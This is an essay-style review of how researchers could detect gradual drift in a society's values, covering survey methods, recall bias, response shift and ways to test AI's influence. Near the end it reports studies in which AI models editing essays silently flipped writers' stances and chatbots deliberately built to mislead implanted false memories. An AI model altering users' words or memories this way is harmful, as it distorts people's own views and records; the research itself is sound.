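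In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described a similar problem in his own profession, which he called the shifting baseline syndrome. Each generation of fisheries scientists took the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal and measured later losses against them. By the time the next generation began work, the stocks had shrunk further, and the new scientists took the smaller stocks as normal. If a stock of 100 loses 30 per cent during each of three successive careers, it falls to 70, then 49, then about 34. About two thirds of the fish are then gone, although no scientist has seen a loss of more than 30 per cent.

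Young adults could likewise treat the values around them as normal and measure change from them. But a scientist with the wrong baseline still wants more fish and would be dismayed by a record of the old catches, whereas a young adult who cares little for privacy may look at a survey from her grandparents' time and feel that nothing important has been lost. Sahoo's claim that people would feel no loss is most plausible here, and it doesn't depend on anyone misremembering the past.

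*Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests how a baseline of this kind might shift with AI. Older adults may meet AI with a settled distinction between people and machines, whereas younger people grew up with talking assistants. In some data, younger people are more willing to think current AI systems are sentient. The paper hypothesizes that older people who revise their view find the change more unsettling because their view has to change more. Nobody has tested this yet. If it is right, the older people who feel the change most clearly will also die first.

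Anyone who measures drift also has to choose a starting date. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a post responding to an essay on the subject, doubts that civilisation was still organised around human flourishing when AI arrived, and suggests that the silent decline may have begun long before. A researcher who took the last year before chatbots as the natural state of human values could repeat the mistake of Pauly's scientists. Researchers can still measure how far values have moved since that year, but it is harder to say that the earlier values were the authentic ones.

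### What Americans think has changed

People can also picture their society's past without recalling their own old opinions, by drawing on films, news, history lessons and what their parents told them. Mastroianni and Dana (2022) tested how accurate that picture is in *Widespread misperceptions of long-term attitude change*. Mastroianni describes the procedure in an informal account of the work, *You're probably wrong about how things have changed*, published on Experimental History.

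They first asked 150 people to name social topics on which American opinion had changed in the past 50 years. They then found 51 questions on these topics that pollsters had asked representative samples at least ten years apart, in the same or nearly the same words. Each person in a nationally representative sample of 943 saw 20 of the questions and estimated what percentage of Americans had given a particular answer in the earliest and latest polls.

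The researchers averaged the estimates for each question so that independent errors would cancel, but the average was still wrong on 49 of the 51 questions. People overestimated the change on 57 per cent of the questions. For instance, they knew that more Americans would vote for a woman as president than in 1978, but thought the increase was much larger than it was. On another 20 per cent they got the direction wrong, which includes seeing a change that had not happened or missing one that had. For example, they thought support for banning handguns had risen since 1987, when it had fallen. They underestimated the change on a further 20 per cent. In 1990, between 40 and 50 per cent of Americans said they would oppose a close relative marrying someone who was Black, Hispanic or Asian. That figure has since dropped below 10 per cent, but people thought the fall was smaller.

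If people inferred society's past opinions from its present ones, they should mostly have underestimated how much opinions had changed, but they mostly overestimated it. Older people were no more accurate than younger people, even about decades that only the older ones had lived through. Women were no better than men at judging changes in attitudes to gender, and members of racial minorities were no better than other people at judging changes in attitudes to race. Mastroianni had expected experience to help in each case. He had also expected wishful thinking to distort people's answers, but supporters and opponents of a view made similar errors about how support for it had changed.

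A second study suggested that people rely on a shared stereotype in which the past was very conservative and the present is much more liberal. Participants answered the same questions and also said what each answer would reveal about a person's politics. They overestimated the shift towards whichever side they regarded as liberal, especially on questions they saw as more political.

This resembles Ross's theory of memory applied to a whole country, with the stereotype as the implicit theory. The earlier formula shows how relying on the stereotype could lead people to get even the direction of change wrong. Support for banning assault weapons fell from 58 to 48 per cent, but participants thought it had risen by about 10 points. Someone who expects a rise of 17 points, and gives that expectation three quarters of the weight and the truth one quarter, would estimate a rise of about 10 points.

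Immigration did not fit the stereotype, as people believed Americans had become more hostile to it when they had become less hostile. Mastroianni suggests people inferred public opinion from Donald Trump's victory in 2016. He cites an experiment by Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck, who surveyed Americans before and after the Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage in 2015. Respondents' own support had not changed, but they thought other people's had risen.

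These mistakes could affect politics. In three further studies, people considered hypothetical histories of public opinion and judged whether Congress would be justified in passing a law. They thought limiting immigration was much more justifiable if support had risen from 42 to 56 per cent, roughly the change people imagined, than if it had fallen from 42 to 35 per cent, the actual change. In the death penalty study, people found a ban easier to justify when support for it had been rising, even though support ended at 50 per cent in both versions. Mastroianni and Dana warn that such errors can "turn imaginary trends into real ones", because people change when they think others are changing.

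In pilot studies, the researchers showed people the actual figures, but this had no effect, mainly because people didn't believe the figures. The researchers therefore used hypothetical histories instead. A society might likewise have an accurate record of how its values have drifted and still reject it.

Mastroianni and Dana started from topics on which people already believed that opinion had changed. This probably made overestimates more common. It also left out any change that nobody had thought of, which limits what the results can show about hidden drift. A slow shift in how much people value solitude, for example, would not have been on the list unless someone had noticed it.

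### Right about direction, wrong about size

A reader of Mastroianni's account objected that the standard for a correct answer was too strict. Each question received about 370 answers. If individual guesses typically varied by 25 points, the average would be precise to within about 1.3 points, so the test could count an error of only 3 points as a bias. The average guess could therefore be counted as wrong on 49 questions and still be roughly right on many of them.

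Vartanova, Eriksson and Strimling (2025) make this objection in detail in *The accuracy of gist*. They reanalysed Mastroianni and Dana's data together with two other American datasets, covering 2,236 people in all. In one of the added datasets, people estimated percentages for today and for 40 years ago. In the other, they said only whether support had gone up or down, and whether by a little or a lot. The three datasets covered 51, 98 and 74 attitudes.

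Perceived changes correlated with real ones at 0.71 or 0.72 in every dataset. Among people who thought an attitude had changed, 70 per cent on average had the direction right, and nearly everyone did when the change was large. Between 92 and 99 per cent of people tended to perceive larger changes where the real changes were larger. Vartanova and colleagues conclude that people know the gist of what has happened, even if they are poor at estimating percentages.

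The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because people can rank changes correctly and still exaggerate all of them. A correlation ignores scale, so if three attitudes rose by 2, 4 and 6 points and people guessed 10, 20 and 30, the correlation would be a perfect 1 even though every guess was five times too high. The 70 per cent figure also leaves out people who thought nothing had changed, which is the error that matters most for a drift nobody notices.

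Even so, the reanalysis is evidence against the claim that a society can't perceive its own changes. If opinion had moved a long way on a subject people discuss, most of them would probably know the direction. But people underestimated the fastest changes, including the one on gay marriage, and were wrong about gun laws and worry about the climate. Vartanova and colleagues suggest that when people have little direct evidence of others' opinions, they infer how opinion should have changed, for example by assuming that support for gun control must have risen after so many mass shootings.

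The reanalysis can't show where people get the gist. The researchers suggest it may come from media coverage, conversations and visible changes in policy. Any of these could become less reliable if people learned what others think from the same AI systems that were influencing everyone. Guilbeault and colleagues make a related point about researchers, who now use AI models to describe a culture while those models are also part of that culture and change it. They argue that this makes a culture's future harder to predict.

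### Changing one's mind about same-sex marriage

Same-sex marriage is a good test, because opinion changed quickly and pollsters asked people whether their own views had changed. In Pew Research Center surveys in the United States, support rose from 33 per cent in 2003 to 49 per cent in 2013. In the 2013 poll, 14 per cent of all adults, or 28 per cent of supporters, said they had changed their minds in favour of it.

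If the whole 16-point rise had come from people changing their minds, the 14 per cent who said they had done so would account for nearly all of it. But some of the rise came from young adults, who were much more favourable than the people they replaced, so the number who said they had changed may match or exceed the number needed to explain the rest. Taken at face value, the poll suggests that people missed very little of the change in their views, far less than the voters of 2016 did.

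The comparison is rough because some of the 14 per cent may have changed their minds before 2003, and because the rise in support is a net figure, which doesn't show how many people moved in each direction. Pew also had no earlier answers from the people it interviewed in 2013. Only a panel survey could show whether those who reported a change had really changed, and whether others had changed and forgotten. Smith suspected that some people guess their old attitude from the national trend, and anyone who did that about same-sex marriage in 2013 would often have been right by luck.

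Luck probably doesn't explain most of it. Same-sex marriage was the subject of referendums, court cases and family arguments, so many people could remember voting or speaking against it. Primary voters likewise remembered whom they had backed better than how they had felt. Many supporters of same-sex marriage were also happy to admit that they had changed their minds. A person who thinks she has become more tolerant has no reason to hide her old view and may even enjoy telling the story.

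This counterexample shows that people in a changing society can notice their own part in the change. It is weaker evidence that they would notice a gradual change that nobody had named or campaigned for. If AI systems gradually made people care a little less about privacy or a little more about success, there might be no vote or argument to remember, and nobody would think to ask them whether they had changed their minds.

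People who noticed that their views on same-sex marriage had changed may still have been wrong about why. About a third of those who told Pew that they had changed their minds said it was because they knew someone who was gay. That explanation is plausible, but people would also give this kind of reason if something else had changed their minds, and a poll can't show which happened.

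## What dated records and repeated surveys can show

Psychologists have detected people misremembering their past attitudes only where someone kept the original answers. Without the questionnaires from the start of term, researchers would have believed the students who read about spanking and then misremembered their earlier views. Paying Germans to remember their views from 2021 recovered part of what they had said, while the 2021 records held all of it. The argument that a society could not notice its values drifting assumes that it has no such records. Real societies have many, so the practical questions are how much these records can show and whether people can still trust them.

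### Four kinds of record

A diary or a dated letter preserves one person's view in their own words. A woman who now lets several companies read her messages may find that she wrote in 2019 that she would never allow it. She learns that she changed and roughly how much, but the only evidence she gets about the cause is what she believed at the time. Diaries also contain little about the values people hold most securely, because few people write down what everyone around them takes for granted.

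A diary written with an AI assistant is weaker evidence of past attitudes than one written alone, because the writer may not know later which opinions were their own. In *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), 184 people thought up ideas and wrote a sentence about each, sometimes with a chatbot's help. A week later, they were less accurate about who had produced what if the chatbot had been involved. They did worst when the idea was theirs and the sentence was the chatbot's, or the other way round.

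A panel survey puts the same questions to the same people at different dates, so it shows whose answers changed. Two interviews can't separate a change of mind from random noise in the answers, but three can, as Bartels explains in *Three Virtues of Panel Data for the Analysis of Campaign Effects*. Suppose interviewers visit people in January, June and September. If the January answers predict the September answers as well as the June ones do, the differences between January and June were probably noise, because a real change of mind in the spring would have made the June answers the better predictor. Using this method on the 1980 presidential campaign, Bartels estimated that noise made up about 25 per cent of the variation in how warmly Americans rated the candidates, and about 40 per cent of the variation in how they rated the candidates' character and President Carter's performance.

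Panels lose members over time, and those who drop out may differ from those who stay. Of the 1,008 Americans who gave the first interview in that campaign, 758 were left by September. Answering the same questions repeatedly can also change how people think about a subject. A panel recruited in 2020 and never given new members would miss everyone who reached adulthood later, so it could not show generational replacement.

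A repeated cross-section puts the same questions to a fresh sample at each date. The American General Social Survey has done this since 1972, and the World Values Survey does it in many countries. Because each new sample includes people who have joined the population since the last one, these surveys can detect generational replacement. Smith cites an analysis of 39 General Social Survey questions in which replacement alone shifted opinion by an average of 13 percentage points between 1972 and 1989. But a repeated cross-section can't show which individuals changed their views.

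Among 137 attitudes that Smith examined, those that changed steadily moved by an average of only 1.1 percentage points a year. If two surveys each reach 1,500 people and about half of the population agrees with a statement, chance alone can make the results differ by about 3.6 points. A change of 1.1 points a year would therefore take more than three years to stand out.

Many of the sudden changes in survey results come from the survey itself. Smith looked at the 36 largest jumps in the General Social Survey up to 1991 and concluded that up to twelve came wholly or partly from changes in how interviewers asked the questions. The share of people reporting a religious experience moved 14.5 points in a year after the question appeared alongside others about the paranormal. In a separate series on whether homosexual relations should be legal, adding the words "in the privacy of their own homes"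 raised support by 12 to 19.5 points. Smith's rule is to keep the measure the same when measuring change.

Archives of text, such as newspapers, speeches and letters, reach further back than surveys and cover subjects that pollsters never asked about. But they contain only the views of people who wrote and whose writing survived, and researchers have to infer those people's values from their words.

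| Record | Did values change? | By how much? | What caused it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diary or dated statement | Yes, for one person | Roughly | Only the writer's opinion |
| Panel survey | Yes, for the people interviewed | Yes, if the questions keep their meaning | Seldom, unless researchers assigned the cause at random |
| Repeated cross-section | Yes, for the population, but not for any individual | Yes, on the same condition | Sometimes, after a sudden event |
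| Archive of text | Perhaps, for the people who wrote | Poorly | No |

None of these records can show whether a change was good.

### When the same answer means something else

A survey can repeat a question word for word and still measure something different, because the people answering it have changed. In 1976, Golembiewski, Billingsley and Yeager, who studied change in organisations, sorted changes in people's answers into three types. *The Measurement and Control of Beta Change* (Bedeian, Armenakis and Gibson, 1980) defines alpha change as a real change, measured on a scale that has stayed the same. Beta change is a change in the person's scale, so that the same thing now gets a different number. Gamma change is a change in what the person thinks the question is about.

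Suppose a survey asks a man in 2020 and again in 2030 how much he values privacy, on a scale from 1 to 7. In 2020 he keeps his messages and whereabouts to himself, and he answers 6.

If by 2030 he shares both with anyone who asks, and answers 3, that is alpha change. Privacy and the numbers mean the same to him as before, so the three-point fall is real.

If he is as guarded as ever in 2030 but most of his friends share their lives publicly, he may seem strict by comparison and answer 7. In this case of beta change, the survey records a one-point rise even though he values privacy as much as before.

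Gamma change would occur if he took privacy in 2020 to mean keeping officials and strangers out of his home and letters, and by 2030 took it to mean choosing which apps may show him advertisements. He might answer 6 both times, but the answers would concern different things, so subtracting one from the other would be meaningless.

Beta change can also hide alpha change, since

recorded change = real change + shift in the scale

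Suppose the man's regard for privacy falls by two points on his old scale. If standards around him also fall, so that he rates himself two points higher by comparison, he will answer 6 both times. A researcher with complete records would conclude that his attitude had not changed, the same mistake that memory would have produced. A larger sample would not help, because everyone who compares themselves with the same changed neighbours would make the same error.

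Bedeian and colleagues propose a correction in which people rate, on each occasion, both how things are and how they would like them to be. The researchers assume that a person's ideal itself cannot change, so if all of a worker's ideal ratings rise by one point, her scale must have moved by one point. If her rating of how often her colleagues share ideas also goes from 3 to 4, the researchers raise the earlier 3 to a 4 to match her new scale, and the apparent improvement disappears.

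This method treats a change in a person's ideal as a change in how she uses the scale or understands the word. That may work for opinions about a workplace, but it would fail badly in a study of value drift, because a value is close to what a person would like the world to be. If someone comes to want less privacy than she used to, her ideal has changed, but the method would never count that change as real.

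*Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures*, a review of health studies, describes other methods that check whether the answers to several questions are still related in the same way. If people who valued privacy in 2020 also distrusted the police, but by 2030 those who value it mostly dislike advertising, the word "privacy" has probably changed its meaning. These methods don't require people to give ideal ratings or remember their past attitudes. They would still miss a change in how people use the scale if it shifted every answer by the same amount, because the pattern among the answers would stay the same.

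### The then-test

*Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021) describes a puzzling result that Howard and his colleagues faced in education research in 1979. People rated themselves as more dogmatic after a programme designed to make them less so, yet in interviews they said the programme was beneficial. Howard's team suspected that the participants' standards had changed. Someone who learns what dogmatism looks like may notice more of it in himself. The team called this change response shift.

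Their remedy was the then-test. After people rate themselves at the end of a programme, researchers ask them to rate how they were at the start, using their present standards. If a man rated his dogmatism 3 before the programme and 4 after it, he appears to have got worse. But if his then-test rating is 6, the researchers conclude that he improved by two points and that his scale moved by three.

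Health researchers took up the idea because seriously ill patients often report a stable or improving quality of life. Vanier and colleagues give the example of a man who rates his back pain at 5 out of 10, then has a much more painful kidney stone, and afterwards rates the same back pain at 3. They also describe people who come to care more about friendships than physical ability after a crippling accident. The second example is a change in values, which complicates measuring quality of life but is what researchers studying value drift want to find.

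The then-test depends on memory, and its design is almost the same as that of the recall experiments. When people's later rating of their past differs from their initial rating, a psychologist who studies memory calls the difference a recall error, while a health researcher may call it response shift. By the then-test's reasoning, the students in the first spanking experiment really changed by 0.44 of a point, and the other 1.35 points came from a change in how they used the scale.

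Wolfe and Williams, however, instructed students to report the number they had given, so a student who remembered circling a 2 would say 2, whatever a 2 now means to her. But a student who had forgotten the number and worked it out from her old opinion could get it wrong because her scale had moved, even if she remembered the opinion perfectly. Some of the recall bias in those experiments may therefore be beta change, and the hidden share may be somewhat smaller than it looks.

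An outside measure sometimes helps decide between explanations. Howard would explain the study skills experiment by saying that the course showed students how poor their earlier skills had been. But their grades were no better than those of students who had not attended, which counts against this explanation. Researchers seldom have a measure like grades for checking what people say about their past values.

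Taminiau-Bloem, Schwartz and colleagues (2015), in *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases*, asked 24 cancer patients to think aloud while answering seven questions before radiotherapy and again on the last day of treatment. The patients then took a then-test, which asked the same questions about how they had been before treatment began. Of 162 then-test answers, 102 differed from the original answer in the period they referred to, the way they described the patient's condition, or both. One man, asked about the week before the first interview, described the time before his cancer diagnosis. The then-test is supposed to keep people's standards of comparison the same, but patients changed them in 83 cases between the last-day questions and the then-test, compared with 70 between the questions before radiotherapy and those on the last day.

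One patient showed the influence of his current rating when he said of his overall health, "So I'll stick with the '5' I've just chosen."

Some researchers have tried to correct for faulty recall. *Response shift, recall bias and their effect on measuring change*, a study of older hospital patients, adjusted for it in then-test answers, which are patients' later ratings of their earlier condition. The study describes itself as the first to do so. But *Does Recalibration Response Shift Alter Perceived Treatment Effects in Patient-Reported Outcomes*, a study of knee surgery patients, reports that no valid method yet separates faulty recall from a change in how patients use the rating scale. That study instead ignored any difference smaller than a tenth of the scale.

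### Tracing a trend to AI

Even if surveys showed that people care less about privacy than they used to, and the questions had kept their meaning, researchers would still have to find out whether AI systems caused the change.

Researchers can sometimes use dated records and repeated surveys to identify a cause by comparing people it reached with people it did not. Smith reports that support for legal abortion rose by 6 to 8.4 points, depending on the question, between 1972 and 1973, after the Supreme Court's decision in Roe v. Wade. The rise was confined to the 85 per cent of people who had heard of the decision. This is good evidence that the decision affected support, because the change was sudden and the 15 per cent who had not heard of it served as a comparison.

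AI's effect on values is harder to isolate. Its use spread over years, at the same time as many other changes, and once nearly everyone uses it, the few who don't will be unusual people. Comparing heavy users with light ones does not solve the problem, because people choose how much to use it. Such choices can complicate even an experiment. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) reports one in which 100 Americans wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and a random 55 of them had access to a chatbot. Of those 55, 28 used it little or not at all to write the text, including 12 who refused to let it write any of the essay. The share of essays that took neither side was 68.9 per cent higher among the heavy users than among people without access.

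Abdulhai and colleagues take this to mean that the chatbot's text failed to convey people's real opinions. That is plausible, but the study randomized only access to the chatbot, not how people used it. The people who let it write their essays may have had no firm view of money, and might have stayed neutral without it. Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who did not would avoid this problem, but it would dilute the effect by including people who hardly used the chatbot.

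Panels can reduce the problem if researchers measure AI use before values change. Bartels makes the same point about election campaigns, where people adjust their stated reasons to fit the candidate they have come to prefer. If researchers first asked a panel about AI in 2026, they could not tell whether heavy use had made people care less about privacy or whether people who cared less about privacy had started using AI sooner. Surveys that began long before chatbots, like the General Social Survey, are especially useful because their older questions provide a baseline.

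People also report their own habits inaccurately. When Bartels estimated how television news had changed opinions in 1980, correcting for measurement errors raised the average effect from 2.1 to 3.2 points on a 100-point scale. It also shrank the effect of party loyalty, which the uncorrected analysis had overstated by more than half. Errors in self-reported AI use could therefore make AI's influence look either smaller or larger than it is.

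A stronger design would be a randomised experiment outside the laboratory. Suppose researchers offer a free AI assistant to a random half of a panel. After a year, 70 per cent of the people offered it use an assistant regularly, compared with 40 per cent of the rest, and the average rating of privacy has fallen by 0.15 points more in the group that received the offer. The offer led an extra 30 per cent of that group to use an assistant, so the estimated average effect on those people is a fall of 0.15 divided by 0.30, or half a point. This assumes the offer affected values only by getting people to use an assistant. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, researchers would need about 1,570 people in each half to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the 0.15-point difference.

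This experiment would measure only the effect of a person's own use, because people without an assistant still read AI-written text and talk to friends who have one. To measure these indirect effects, researchers would have to introduce an assistant in some towns or schools before others, in random order, and compare whole communities.

Both designs need people who don't yet use AI. Once few such people remain, researchers could pay a random group of users to stop, but a lasting change in values would persist after they stopped. If people who gave up AI for three months valued privacy no more than before, AI might never have affected their view of privacy, or it might have changed it permanently. A company could still give random groups of users different versions of the same assistant, but comparing the groups would show whether the versions' effects differ, but not any effects they share.

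### Records that AI systems have altered

A record is useful as evidence because it stays the same when people change. If AI systems edit, summarise or illustrate the record, it may change along with people.

Abdulhai and colleagues tested this with essays about self-driving cars that 86 university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT. The students had revised their essays after expert advice, and the researchers gave the same drafts and advice to three AI models. The students made small changes in varied directions, while all three models made larger changes in a common direction, and many of the edited essays became more favourable to the cars. One student had concluded that the perks did not outweigh the cons, so America was perhaps not ready. A model asked only to correct the grammar changed this to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, and deleted the "perhaps".

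When the researchers asked for a general revision, the models also increased positive language by 37 to 54 per cent. A historian who used word counts to track public feeling could wrongly conclude that society had become more cheerful. AI can also distort records of people's judgements. Abdulhai and colleagues cite an analysis that classified 21 per cent of the reviews for a 2026 machine learning conference as AI-generated, and they found that such reviews scored papers one point higher on average than human ones. At that rate, the average score would rise by about 0.2 points without any human reviewer becoming more generous.

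Old survey files are safer, since storing a column of numbers doesn't require an AI model. But few people read the files, and a growing number may learn their contents from AI summaries. Several experiments suggest that such summaries could distort people's memory. In *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), 180 people read an article, and some then read a misleading AI summary or discussed the article with a misleading chatbot. The summary increased false memories of the article, and the chatbot increased them more.

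In an earlier experiment on pictures, described in *Synthetic Human Memories*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people 24 images, let them play Pac-Man for two minutes, and then showed them a second set. Some people saw a second set in which AI had altered half of the images, for example by removing melting ice or adding a military vehicle. Everyone then answered questions about the originals. The table gives the share of answers about the altered images that were false memories.

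| What people saw the second time | False memories |
|---|---|
| The original images | 19% |
| AI-made videos of the original images | 24% |
| AI-edited images | 31% |
| AI-made videos of the edited images | 39% |

People formed the false memories even though they saw that the images were labeled as AI-enhanced. They had no reason to think the label meant that a glacier was missing, and photographs on phones seldom have clearer labels.

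In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a film of a robbery, then had an AI police chatbot interview some of them. Five of its questions contained false details, such as a car when the robbers had come on foot, and the researchers had told it to agree with people's answers and praise them. The people it interviewed then gave false answers to 36.4 per cent of questions about those details, compared with 10.8 per cent for people who had no interview. After a week the figures were 36.8 and 20.4 per cent. The chatbot's effect had shrunk because the people who had no interview misremembered more.

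The researchers made the chatbots misleading on purpose, and the experiments tested memories of an article, some pictures and a robbery. None tested people's memories of their own opinions, which they probably know better than the details of a stranger's robbery. The choice blindness experiments are more relevant, because a false record of people's own answers shifted their attitudes. An AI summary that misdescribed an old diary could have the same effect, and its reader would have even less reason to be suspicious, because she had asked for the summary.

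Simple steps can protect the record from alteration. An archive can keep the dated original beside every edited or summarised version, and a survey organisation can publish its raw answers. Readers may still disbelieve the record, as people disbelieved the figures that Mastroianni and Dana showed them.

### Seeing the old answer

Researchers should ask for someone's current view before showing them an old answer, because the old answer can pull the new one towards it, as it did in the television experiment.

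Suppose a woman rates the importance of privacy at 3 and then sees that she rated it at 7 in 2020. If she trusts the record and uses the scale the same way now as she did then, she can no longer say that she has always felt this way. She may accept that her view changed and still prefer her current one, because she thinks she used to worry too much.

She may be right. Perhaps she feared harm that never came, and learned from it. Or perhaps the services that protected her privacy closed, and she stopped wanting what she could no longer have. Vanier and colleagues list this second process among the causes of response shift. They call it adaptive preferences, in which people unconsciously change what they want to suit the options they have. Her ratings of 7 and 3 don't show which of these happened.

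A person's written reason for an attitude would be more useful to her later than a numerical rating. If she wrote in 2020 that she was afraid of employers reading her messages, she can check whether employers now read them. If they don't, she may have learned that her fear was exaggerated. If they do and she doesn't mind, she was right about what would happen and has stopped caring about it. She would call that change growing up, though her younger self would call it a loss, and she can't determine from the record which view is right.
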